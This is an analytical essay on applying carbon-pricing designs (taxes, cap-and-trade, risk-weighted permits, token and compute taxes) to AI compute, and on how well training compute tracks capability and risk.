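# Carbon Pricing as a Model for Taxing or Capping AI Compute

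## How carbon pricing works and what computing power is

Carbon pricing makes firms pay for the carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases they release. A government can tax each tonne, or it can cap total emissions, issue tradable permits up to that cap, and let trading between firms set the price. According to the World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026), governments had 87 such policies in place by May 2026, seven more than a year earlier. They covered nearly a third of the world's emissions and raised over $107 billion in 2025.

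Several writers now propose similar policies for computing power, the main physical ingredient of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They would tax it, or cap it and let firms trade the right to use it, hoping to limit the dangers of the most capable systems. Whether the comparison holds depends on how carbon pricing works and on what a government would be pricing with AI.

### Charging for harm

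An external cost is a cost that an activity puts on people who have no part in it. A cement works pays for its coal and its kiln, but other people bear the cost of its carbon dioxide, in failed harvests and flooded houses. Because the works does not pay for this harm, it emits more than it otherwise would. The British economist Arthur Pigou worked out the standard remedy in 1920. Economists call it a Pigouvian levy, and it is a charge equal to the marginal damage, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

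Suppose a factory emits four tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, and each tonne does €80 of harm. Avoiding the first tonne would cost the factory €20, the second €50, the third €70 and the fourth €110. Without a levy, the manager avoids none of them, and other people bear €320 of harm. With a levy of €80 a tonne, the manager avoids the first three, because each costs less to avoid than the levy, and pays the levy on the fourth. Avoiding those three tonnes costs €140 and prevents €240 of harm, a net gain to society of €100. The factory should still emit the fourth tonne, because avoiding it would cost €110 and prevent only €80 of harm.

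A levy of €40 would have stopped only one tonne, and a levy of €120 would have stopped all four, so the official who sets the rate has to estimate the harm correctly. But if every tonne does the same harm, the official doesn't need to know anything about the works' costs, which is a large part of why the levy appeals to economists.

### Capping and trading

A government can also limit the quantity of emissions directly. It decides how many tonnes firms may emit in total over a period (the cap) and issues that many allowances, each covering one tonne. At the end of the period, every firm hands in allowances to match its emissions, and a firm with too few must buy more from firms with extra.

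Suppose a power station and a steelworks each emit 100 tonnes. The power station can cut its emissions for €30 a tonne by burning gas instead of coal. The steelworks has no such option, and its cuts would cost €100 a tonne. The government wants total emissions to fall from 200 tonnes to 120, so it issues 120 allowances and gives each firm 60. If the firms cannot trade, each must cut 40 tonnes. If they can trade, the power station cuts 80 tonnes and sells its 40 spare allowances to the steelworks for, say, €60 each.

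| | Power station | Steelworks | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting one tonne | €30 | €100 | |
| Cuts without trade | 40 tonnes for €1,200 | 40 tonnes for €4,000 | 80 tonnes for €5,200 |
| Cuts with trade | 80 tonnes for €2,400 | none | 80 tonnes for €2,400 |
| Sale of 40 allowances at €60 | receives €2,400 | pays €2,400 | |
| Final cost with trade | €0 | €2,400 | €2,400 |

Emissions total 120 tonnes either way, but trade cuts the firms' combined cost by more than half, and both firms gain. The saving comes entirely from the difference between their costs, €30 and €100, so two firms with identical costs would gain nothing by trading. The €60 price is arbitrary, since any price between €30 and €100 would leave both firms better off. With only two firms, the price depends on bargaining. In a market with thousands, competition narrows the range to almost nothing.

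The government sets the price of emissions under a tax and the quantity under a cap, and it learns the other only after companies respond. If it had charged €60 a tonne instead, the power station would have cut all 100 of its tonnes and the steelworks none, for a total cut 20 tonnes larger than the target.

The European Union runs the best-known cap, the EU Emissions Trading System, and lowers it every year. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP) is a forum of governments that run or plan such markets. Its *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* describes the EU's market as the oldest cap-and-trade system in force. The market started in 2005 with power stations and heavy industry, then added aviation in 2012 and large ships in 2024. It covered over 10,000 installations and airlines even before it included ships.

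An allowance cost €75.36 on average in the first quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*, which averages auction prices. SteelOrbis, a steel trade publication, reports in *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* that the Commission's figure for the third quarter was €82.32.

Emissions from the sectors covered by the EU Emissions Trading System have fallen by more than 50% since 2005, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. The carbon price helped cut emissions, but the 50% figure alone doesn't show by how much. Over the same years, European governments subsidised wind and solar power, the 2009 recession cut industrial output, and gas displaced coal, partly because of fuel prices. The Commission therefore gave the system too much credit when it said in April 2026 that the system itself had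 halved emissions, in a statement the shipping magazine Marine Link carried as *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026).

### The usual lessons for design

Economists and officials draw mostly the same lessons from two decades of these markets. Most of the facts below come from the EU because it has the longest record.

1. Charge for a unit that officials can measure and that tracks the harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever chimney it leaves. The EU also chose its territory with measurement in mind: the European Commission's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* explains that the system concentrates on emissions that firms can measure, report and verify with a high level of accuracy.

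2. Have independent checkers go through the reports. In the EU an accredited verifier must approve each firm's annual emissions report before the firm hands in its allowances. The European Commission rates compliance as very high, and it includes the shipping companies in their first year. It is grading its own system there.

3. Do not issue too many allowances, because a glut makes them cheap and takes away the reason to cut. The surplus in the EU stood at 1,023,494,202 allowances in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*. That is roughly a year's emissions for the whole system.

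4. Auction the allowances rather than give them away. A free allowance is a gift of something the firm could sell. EU industries such as steel still receive many, but a border charge is gradually replacing them, and for 2026 to 2030 this will withhold about 211 million free allowances, by the Commission's count in SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*. At the third-quarter price those would be worth about €17 billion.

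5. Put a floor under the price, or keep a reserve that absorbs surplus allowances. Without one, firms that plan for decades have little to go on. Even with a reserve in place, the EU price fell 29% over three months in early 2026, as the EU's financial markets regulator reported in ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026).

6. Watch for leakage, the movement of the activity to places that do not regulate it. If European steel pays for carbon and imported steel does not, steelmaking may simply move abroad. The EU's answer is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), under which importers of steel, cement and some other goods buy certificates at the allowance price. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to extend it to 180 further products, washing machines among them. It wants to close an obvious way around the charge, which is to import the finished machine in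 place of the steel.

7. Give the money back where voters can see it, if the policy is to last. The world's carbon tax revenue fell by 20% in 2025, to $27 billion, largely because Canada abolished its federal fuel charge that April, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. Ottawa had been sending most of that money back to households as rebates. So the Canadian case supports the lesson only on the usual explanation of it, that many households never connected the payments with the charge.

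The list could still change, even in Europe. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed another revision of the system, with more support for industrial investment (*Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*, 2026).

### Compute

Compute is the work that computer hardware does to train or run an AI system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The algorithms are the instructions that the hardware follows to process the data. All three inputs depend on human skill.

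Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A leading AI chip of 2022 could carry out about 10^15 (a million billion) of them every second, so 10,000 such chips running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs perform fewer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Some laws already attach duties to models whose training took more than a stated number of FLOP.

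AI developers use compute for training and inference. Training produces the model. Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, the computer processes vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts these numbers until the network performs well. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, and the amount of compute it takes depends on the size of the network, the quantity of data and the number of passes over that data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Each answer takes little compute, but a developer can run many copies of the model at once.

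By a common rule of thumb, a network with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion FLOP to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^15 FLOP, or one second's work for one of the chips above. About 86 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run, and at a billion answers a day, users would reach that total in under three months. A charge on training alone and a charge on all compute could therefore cover very different amounts of compute and fall on different firms.

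Governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, and it is hard to stop them. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects. Large-scale training needs thousands of them, in data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, and an inspector can count the operations they perform.

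Few companies make AI chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, followed by Google, AMD and others. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. It prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest data centres that rent out computing power, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the computing power they use. Meta and xAI build large data centres mainly for their own models.

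A regulator of compute would deal with a few dozen companies at most, whereas the EU's carbon market covers over 10,000 installations. Having so few companies would make compute much easier to count, but it would also remove the many buyers and sellers on which the price in a carbon market depends. Even if compute is easy to count, it may not track danger the way tonnes of carbon dioxide track warming. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that small, specialised models could pose major risks.

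### Three aims of an AI levy

A government might charge for compute for three different reasons, and they call for different charges.

A government might charge for compute to raise revenue. If software takes over work that people now do, income tax and payroll contributions shrink, and a charge on compute could replace some of the loss. For that purpose, the ideal charge changes behaviour as little as possible, because it raises money only if firms keep using compute.

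A government might want a charge on computing power to slow job losses. Such a charge should make it more expensive to use AI in place of a worker. It should therefore apply to inference in offices and factories, because training a model puts nobody out of work until someone deploys it.

Or it might want to reduce the risk of serious harm, such as an accident with a very capable system or criminals using one to attack computer networks or design a weapon. The charge then works only if developers change what they do. If a levy adds 2% to the cost of compute and every developer carries on as before, it raises all the money the treasury hoped for without making anyone safer. A levy that led developers to drop their most dangerous projects might raise almost nothing. The EU's carbon market has managed for a while to raise money as emissions fall. Its auctions brought in €43.2 billion in 2025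 while emissions fell by 2%, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026), but the number of allowances left to sell shrinks with the cap.

The aim considered here is reducing risk, which is what makes carbon pricing a natural model. The harm is external in Pigou's sense, since the developer takes the profit from a new model while other people bear much of the risk. The levy on a training run should therefore equal the extra harm expected from it. If a run adds one chance in a million of a disaster that would cost other people €1 trillion, the right levy is €1 million. Climate officials doing the same calculation can at least start from a measured tonne of emissions, but nobody has yet found a way to measure how much a training run adds to the chance of a disaster.

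## The proposals to tax, cap or trade AI compute

Some people who want to put a price on compute have tried to work around that problem. Others don't face it, because they want to save electricity or raise money for the government.

### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, proposes basing permits on compute but adjusting the number required according to risk. A regulator would identify high-stakes training runs by their compute and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute those runs may use in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits to cover their runs. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and how easily others could misuse its model, and their findings would set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer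 must hold.

He gives no figures, so suppose that one permit covers 10^24 FLOP and costs €1 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 100 permits before any weighting. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 80, and a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150. The careless developer pays €70 million more for the same computation, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount on security and testing to lower its multiplier to 0.8. This incentive is the main attraction of the scheme, since a plain tax on compute doesn't reward developers for doing the same computation more safely.

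However, the reward depends on the price of a permit, which depends on how much developers want to train. If investment in AI slumped and permits fell to €100,000, the gap between the two developers would shrink to €7 million, although the careless one would be just as dangerous as before. A fixed fee attached to the multiplier would avoid this.

The multiplier also makes the cap limit risk-weighted compute instead of total compute. A thousand permits allow 1,250 units of compute if every developer scores 0.8, but only about 667 if every developer scores 1.5. This is sensible if the scores are right, because the regulator cares about total risk and has no reason to object to a larger amount of safer compute. If the evaluators are too generous, total compute rises without any developer breaking a rule. Developers will therefore try to lower their scores by any means available, as banks do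 when supervisors charge them by risk.

Christoph would enforce the permits through random audits and escalating penalties, to make compliance cheaper than evasion. On the figures above, a developer that cheats to get from 1.5 to 0.8 saves €70 million. If auditors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed €700 million to make cheating unprofitable. Few regulators impose fines of that size, so the scheme needs either frequent audits or unusually large penalties.

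The money from auctioning permits would pay for auditors, testing facilities and public work on safety. Much of it would be spent in middle powers and emerging economies in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America that have none of these today and depend on a few other countries for chips and cloud services. But auditors' budgets would rise and fall with the permit price, so a slump would weaken both inspections and the reward for safety.

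He acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, and he would use permits alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses of AI. He expects it to be hard to define a high-stakes run and to stop developers from splitting a large run into several below the threshold, and he worries that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private research. He replies that carbon markets and bank regulation show that imperfect pricing is better than none. That is a fair reading of the carbon record, but it applies to AI only if the permit price falls mostly on the dangerous runs. He also leaves open who the regulator would be and how it would choose the cap, which is the most important decision in a carbon market.

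### Rights to build chips and robots

*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, contains a cap-and-trade scheme on a far larger scale. Released in July 2026 and written by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, it is a story that runs year by year to 2040. It follows a course of action called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project stressed is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. It would otherwise arrive in 2030.

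Most of the safety in Plan A comes from controls other than the price. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, the two governments take control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, expecting to find 98.5% of them. They move the chips into data centres that inspectors from both countries can enter. A shared ceiling limits how capable the models there may become. The governments raise it together until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work on making AI trustworthy.

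The cap on machines deals with another danger. In the story, by the early 2030s AI can do most office work and run factories, and economies grow at unprecedented rates. Astral Codex Ten points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase ninefold in ten years. The countries in the agreement fear a new arms race, and they fear that someone will use the new industry to make terrible weapons. So they confine AI-run industry to special zones under inspection, and they cap the number of robots and the amount of compute. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction permits for this scarce capacity, and companies that want more machines have to bid for them.

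For 2032, the scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots and 5 billion chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022. Demand for robots is so high that a permit for one costs around $200,000. Together, the chips could in principle carry out the training run of 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP described earlier in about 17 seconds, so the cap puts no practical limit on any single training run. It slows the growth of the machine economy as a whole, and the separate ceiling on capability has to limit individual models.

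Accounts of the growth rate differ. In the scenario's text, the governments hold robot and compute production to "only" fourfold growth a year, but Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that nations cap growth at one doubling a year. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies the starting number by 1,024, while doubling multiplies it by 32. The doubling may refer to the whole economy, which grows by about 85% a year at that point in the summary, and the fourfold limit to the machines. Where the two accounts conflict, the scenario's text should prevail.

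Under the plan, as quoted in Benzinga's news report *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the American government would pay out most of the compute and robot permit fees to all American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. The dividend would start at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Some money would also go abroad, at first an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China.

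The robot permits alone would cover the first year's dividend. At $200,000 each, permits for all 80 million robots would raise $16 trillion, about half of America's current annual output. Paying $45,000 to some 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion.

Astral Codex Ten says the government would peg the dividend to compute, and gives a different path for it, from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The second figure is 64 times the first, which is what three years of fourfold growth would produce. So this path also supports the fourfold cap if the payments begin in 2032, as they do in the news report.

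In Rodriguez and Cox's account, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and nearly everyone lives on the dividend. Because the dividend is pegged to compute, every voter then gains when the government issues more permits, as long as the price holds up. Carbon rebates create some of the same pressure to loosen the cap, but the EU cap shrinks each year by law, whereas the compute cap already rises fourfold. The dividend may still be needed, because voters who gained nothing from the agreement might abandon it.

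The dividend also depends on the growth forecasts. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, puts growth in 2032 at 50% under the plan and reports that critics dispute the assumptions behind it, especially how fast businesses adopt AI and how much automated research speeds up further research. If the critics are right, companies will want fewer robots than the cap allows, and the permits will be worth nothing, like carbon allowances in a glut. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the projections are too optimistic but says the plan would survive much less dramatic growth. That seems right for the inspections and the ceiling on capability, which don't need a high permit price, but it is hard to see how the dividend would survive.

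Ordinary computers and games consoles also contain chips, and someone could in theory gather enough of them to train a dangerous model. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would act if production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level. They could extend cap-and-trade to that hardware, require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they are useless for AI training, or cap only the chips that have not been redesigned.

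A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting research on algorithms continue. He guesses that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A does nearly the opposite, slowing research on algorithms and letting compute grow. The commenter's cap on compute would itself be the main safety measure, which makes it much closer to a carbon cap.

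### A cap on running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi copy carbon trading more closely than the other proposals do. They want AI companies to use less electricity, and they want universities and small companies to be able to compete with the giants, aims that have little to do with preventing catastrophe. They estimate that OpenAI answers about 2.5 billion prompts a day at 8 × 10^14 FLOP each, or roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and that generating the electricity for this releases around 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day. They also think a less concentrated industry would be safer because a few firms would no longer hold unchecked power. But more competitors at the frontier could just as well mean a faster race.

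Their cap would cover inference only. They consider a cap on training too harsh and too damaging to research, so a developer could train any model it liked without holding a single allowance. The government would hand out the allowances free, because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. Each company would receive

A = O × B × C

where O is the company's output, B is a benchmark for how much energy a unit of output should need, and C is an adjustment that the government can raise to help a company or lower to penalise it. Officials in Europe and California use the same formula for factories. In a steelworks, O is tonnes of steel and B is the carbon dioxide that an efficient plant releases per tonne. For AI, they propose that O should be the number of FLOP the company uses and B the energy per FLOP. A company whose own chips need E units of energy per FLOP can then run F =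 A/E FLOP before it has to buy more allowances.

To show that the scheme cuts computation, they model one company choosing how much compute, x, to use in a year. More compute makes the model's answers better, and they write the remaining error as 1/x^k, where a larger k means that the error falls faster. Each unit of compute costs a. The company wants the sum of the two, 1/x^k + ax, to be as small as possible. One more unit of compute reduces the error by k/x^(k+1), so the company keeps adding compute until that gain has fallen to a. This happens at

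x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses the square root of 100, which is 10 units.

Now the government gives the company an allowance of F, and it can buy or sell allowances at a price b. Each unit of compute it uses costs a directly, and also costs b because the company can no longer sell that allowance. The full cost of a unit is a + b, and the same reasoning gives

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

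With b also equal to 0.01, the company uses the square root of 50, or about 7.1 units, which cuts its compute by 29%. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies under cap-and-trade provably use less compute.

The algebra is correct, but the allowance F appears nowhere in the answer. The company uses 7.1 units whether the government is strict or lavish:

| Free allowance | Compute used | Trade | Company's payoff |
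|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 | none | −0.20 |
| 5 | 7.1 | buys 2.1 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 7.1 | sells 2.9 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 7.1 | sells 92.9 | +0.72 |

The company's payoff is any income from selling allowances, minus the error and the costs. A larger allowance makes the company richer and changes nothing else. All the reduction comes from the price b, which the model takes as given. At b = 0.001 the company would use 9.5 units, and at b = 0.1 only 3.0. A plain tax of b on each unit would have the same effect on computation, so the model shows that charging for something reduces its use, but not how tight a cap should be.

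In a real market the cap would matter, because it would determine the price. Suppose that a hundred identical companies each receive an allowance of 10. At a price of 0.01, they all want to sell 2.9, so the price falls to zero and they all go back to using 10 units. If each received 5 instead, they would all try to buy, and the price would rise to 0.03, where each company is content with 5. The two rows in the table where the company does better under the scheme than without it therefore depend on buyers that the model leaves out.

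The allocation rule causes more trouble. If O is the company's own current use of compute, the free allowance F grows with use instead of staying fixed. When a company's chips exactly match the benchmark and C is 1, the government gives it enough allowances to cover each extra FLOP it runs. The scheme therefore adds nothing to its marginal cost, and it uses 10 units, as it would with no scheme. A company whose chips need a third less energy than the benchmark receives 1.5 allowances for each one it needs. It sells the extra half, which amounts to a subsidy of 0.005 per unit of compute, so its cost per unit falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and its computation rises to 14.1 units.

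Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU bases output on a two-year rolling average. That delays the extra allowances but doesn't remove them, and any company that plans ahead will count on them. So the rule encourages companies to buy efficient chips, which may save electricity, but does little to limit total compute. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies improve, and total FLOP to fall as a result. But a tighter benchmark only removes the subsidy to efficient companies and charges inefficient ones for the energy they use beyond it, without limiting any company's total compute.

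They also describe an older method that would fix this, in which the government bases each company's allowance on its use in a fixed past period and cuts it by a set fraction each year. Using more compute now would then earn a company no extra allowances, so every unit would cost the full a + b. But new companies, which have no past use, would receive no allowances, and helping them was one of the scheme's two purposes. Auctioning the allowances would avoid both problems.

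The scheme is indirect even as a way to cut carbon emissions. Where power stations already need carbon allowances, as in the EU, a data centre pays for its emissions through its electricity bill and pays less if it buys clean power.

### Taxes on compute and on tokens

A government could set a tax instead of issuing allowances. The options differ mainly in where the tax falls. A compute tax falls on the company that runs the chips, so it covers both training and inference. A token tax falls on the text a model produces, when the developer sells it to a user. A tax on data centres' electricity also covers training and inference, in proportion to the power each uses.

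Economists have proposed these taxes for several purposes. In 2024 Hebous and Vernon-Lin suggested a tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centres to reduce pollution. Bornstein and Bedi give an estimate that OpenAI uses 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day for prompts, on which it would owe about $44,000 a day, or $16 million a year. That is a small bill for a company with billions in revenue and would hardly influence which models it builds. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax would treat a data centre on clean power the same as one powered by gas.

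The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood discuss the token tax as a way to raise revenue, in a public finance paper first prepared for a conference at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. They argue that if machines reduce the revenue from taxes on wages, governments could at first rely on taxing consumption. If AI systems later use much of the economy's output for their own operation, they argue, governments would have to tax those systems directly. Bornstein and Bedi cite the token tax as a way to penalise wasteful use of AI, but a footnote on the first page of Korinek and Lockwood's paper limits its subject to raising revenue. The tax rate that raises the most money would match the right charge for risk only by coincidence.

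Developers would rather delay new taxes. According to Windfall Trust, Anthropic has proposed a three-stage response to job losses. It would start now with capital accounts and wage insurance, expand unemployment insurance if joblessness reached recession levels, and turn to basic-income payments and new kinds of tax only if unemployment rose above any level on record. There is a sound case for this order, since the income tax doesn't need replacing while people still pay it, though Anthropic would also be among the first to pay a new tax on AI. Benzinga reports that OpenAI was said to be offering the American government a 5% stake in the company, which would give the public a share of the profits without a charge on compute.

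None of these revenue schemes would do much for safety. A developer that trains a dangerous model without selling access to it, or uses AI agents for its own research, produces no taxable tokens. Many countries also rent their AI from foreign companies that run it on chips abroad, so a domestic compute tax would miss most of the profits and would not reach the dangerous training runs.

One idea that Bornstein and Bedi list does aim at safety. They suggest that a developer could pay a deposit, much like a bottle deposit, and get it back with interest if its model has caused no safety problems after a set time. Nobody would have to estimate the danger in advance, because the refund depends on what happens. But under this scheme the developer can lose no more than its deposit, so a €100 million deposit gives it no more reason to prevent a €1 trillion disaster than a €100 million one.

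### When taxing an input wastes output

Economists' standard objection to taxes on compute and tokens is that businesses use AI as an input. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government raising revenue should tax final consumption rather than the inputs to production. A tax on inputs pushes companies towards methods that use more resources, which leaves the country with less to consume.

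Suppose a translation agency can translate a document with AI for €40 or with a human translator for €50, so it uses AI. If the government puts a token tax of €20 per document on the AI, its cost rises to €60 and the agency goes back to the human translator. The government collects nothing, and each translation takes €10 more of real resources. If the government instead taxed each finished translation by €20, whether AI or a human produced it, the agency would keep using AI and the government would collect the €20.

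This is a strong argument against a token tax on businesses that is meant only to raise revenue. It doesn't apply to tokens that households buy for their own use, because those are final consumption. It is also weaker where the government cannot do what the theorem assumes, for example if it has no good way to tax developers' profits or help workers who lose their jobs. A government that wants to protect those workers may accept some waste, because the tax is then meant to bring businesses back to the human translator.

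The theorem assumes that the input harms nobody outside the deal, so it doesn't apply to a levy aimed at risk. If each AI translation did €15 of harm to other people, its true cost would be €55, and the human translator at €50 would be cheaper. A €15 levy would lead the agency to choose the human translator. A levy equal to the harm doesn't waste output, because it corrects a price that was too low.

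That defence applies only to the part of a levy that matches the harm. Suppose two training runs use the same compute. One produces a weather model that endangers nobody, and its developer expects a profit of €10 million. The other produces a very capable general system, with an expected profit of €40 million and an expected harm to other people of €50 million. The right levies are zero for the weather model and €50 million for the general system. With these levies, only the weather model goes ahead.

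Suppose the regulator sees only compute and charges both runs €25 million. The developer of the weather model drops it, and society loses €10 million for no gain in safety. The other developer still makes €15 million after paying, so it goes ahead, and society loses another €10 million because the harm exceeds the profit before the levy by that amount. The objection about wasted output is right about the weather model, and the levy also fails to stop the harmful run. A levy on compute avoids the objection only to the extent that runs using more compute are more dangerous.

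## Whether computing power measures AI risk as a tonne measures warming

Climate officials can charge the same price for a tonne of carbon dioxide whichever chimney it comes from. The reasons for this also show how to judge whether a FLOP can measure AI risk.

### Why the tonne works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, found that warming rises almost in a straight line with the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted. Its *Summary for Policymakers* gives a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. On that estimate, each tonne adds about half a trillionth of a degree, regardless of when it is emitted.

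It also makes no difference who emits the tonne, because carbon dioxide lasts for centuries and mixes through the whole atmosphere. The scientists' estimate could be wrong by a third or more, but it would be wrong by the same proportion for every emitter, so no firm would pay too much compared with another.

Officials can therefore work backwards from a temperature to a cap. According to the IPCC, people could emit another 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. For 2°C the figure is 1,350 billion tonnes.

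A tonne measures warming better than it measures damage. The second degree of warming may do more harm than the first, and the IPCC cannot rule out abrupt changes such as much faster melting of Antarctic ice. Still, all the tonnes emitted in one year add to the same total, so it makes sense to charge a single price for them.

For a FLOP to measure risk as well as a tonne measures warming, danger would have to rise with compute in some known way. A FLOP would also have to represent the same amount of danger whichever developer used it, this year or next.

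### Training compute and capability

Nobody can measure how danger depends on compute, so researchers measure how capability depends on it instead, usually using scores on standard tests. Capability is a rough guide to danger. For example, a model that cannot write working code cannot attack a computer network.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. After adjusting for each model's release date and developer, ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute, and about 83% with a hundred times.

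Among the very best models, compute accounts for nearly all of the improvement in scores. The top score rose from 30% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) at the start of the period to 85% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) at the end. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between those two models, which alone would have been enough to produce the gain. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the differences in scores. Even among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

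Some of the compute figures for the largest models are outsiders' guesses, but the main result holds without them. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because they had no data on how much compute these models use to answer. Reasoning models have driven much of the progress since late 2024, so the link between training compute and capability is probably looser now than the study found.

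*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of skills. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, it compares models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share methods and data. Ten times more compute added about 0.39 points on average.

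Each such step costs ten times as much as the one before. At the €1 million per 10^24 FLOP used in the earlier example of risk-weighted permits, a developer would pay an extra €90 million to go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and an extra €900 million to go from 10^26 to 10^27. Both steps add 0.39 points. A flat price per FLOP would be right only if the second step added ten times as much danger as the first, which is possible, but no measurement supports it.

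OpenAI's GPT-5 is also better than GPT-4.5, the model before it, but probably took less compute to train. It came out in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, and scored 0.56 points higher on the same scale, roughly what the best models usually gain in a year. The compute estimate comes from *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

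The explanation is how developers divide up training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers make it more useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then they found ways to get much more out of post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, while the new methods could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. On those figures, a levy proportional to training compute would have fallen by almost 90% for an equally capable model.

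Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with its next flagship model, because post-training was growing fast enough to soon use as much compute as pre-training. It also thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Compute may therefore track capability fairly well for a whole company over several years, even though it can rank two models in the wrong order.

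### What a FLOP buys from one year to the next

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and their estimates of its speed differ by a factor of twenty.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, a threefold fall each year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of about fivefold to just under twofold. Ho's later work with Denain puts the fall at about sixfold a year, but two of the three Llama generations gave fourfold and fivefold, and the last gave twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no improvement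 to fiftyfold.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median across levels is a sixteenfold reduction in compute per year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement is about sixtyfold.

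The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today to need only 10^25.

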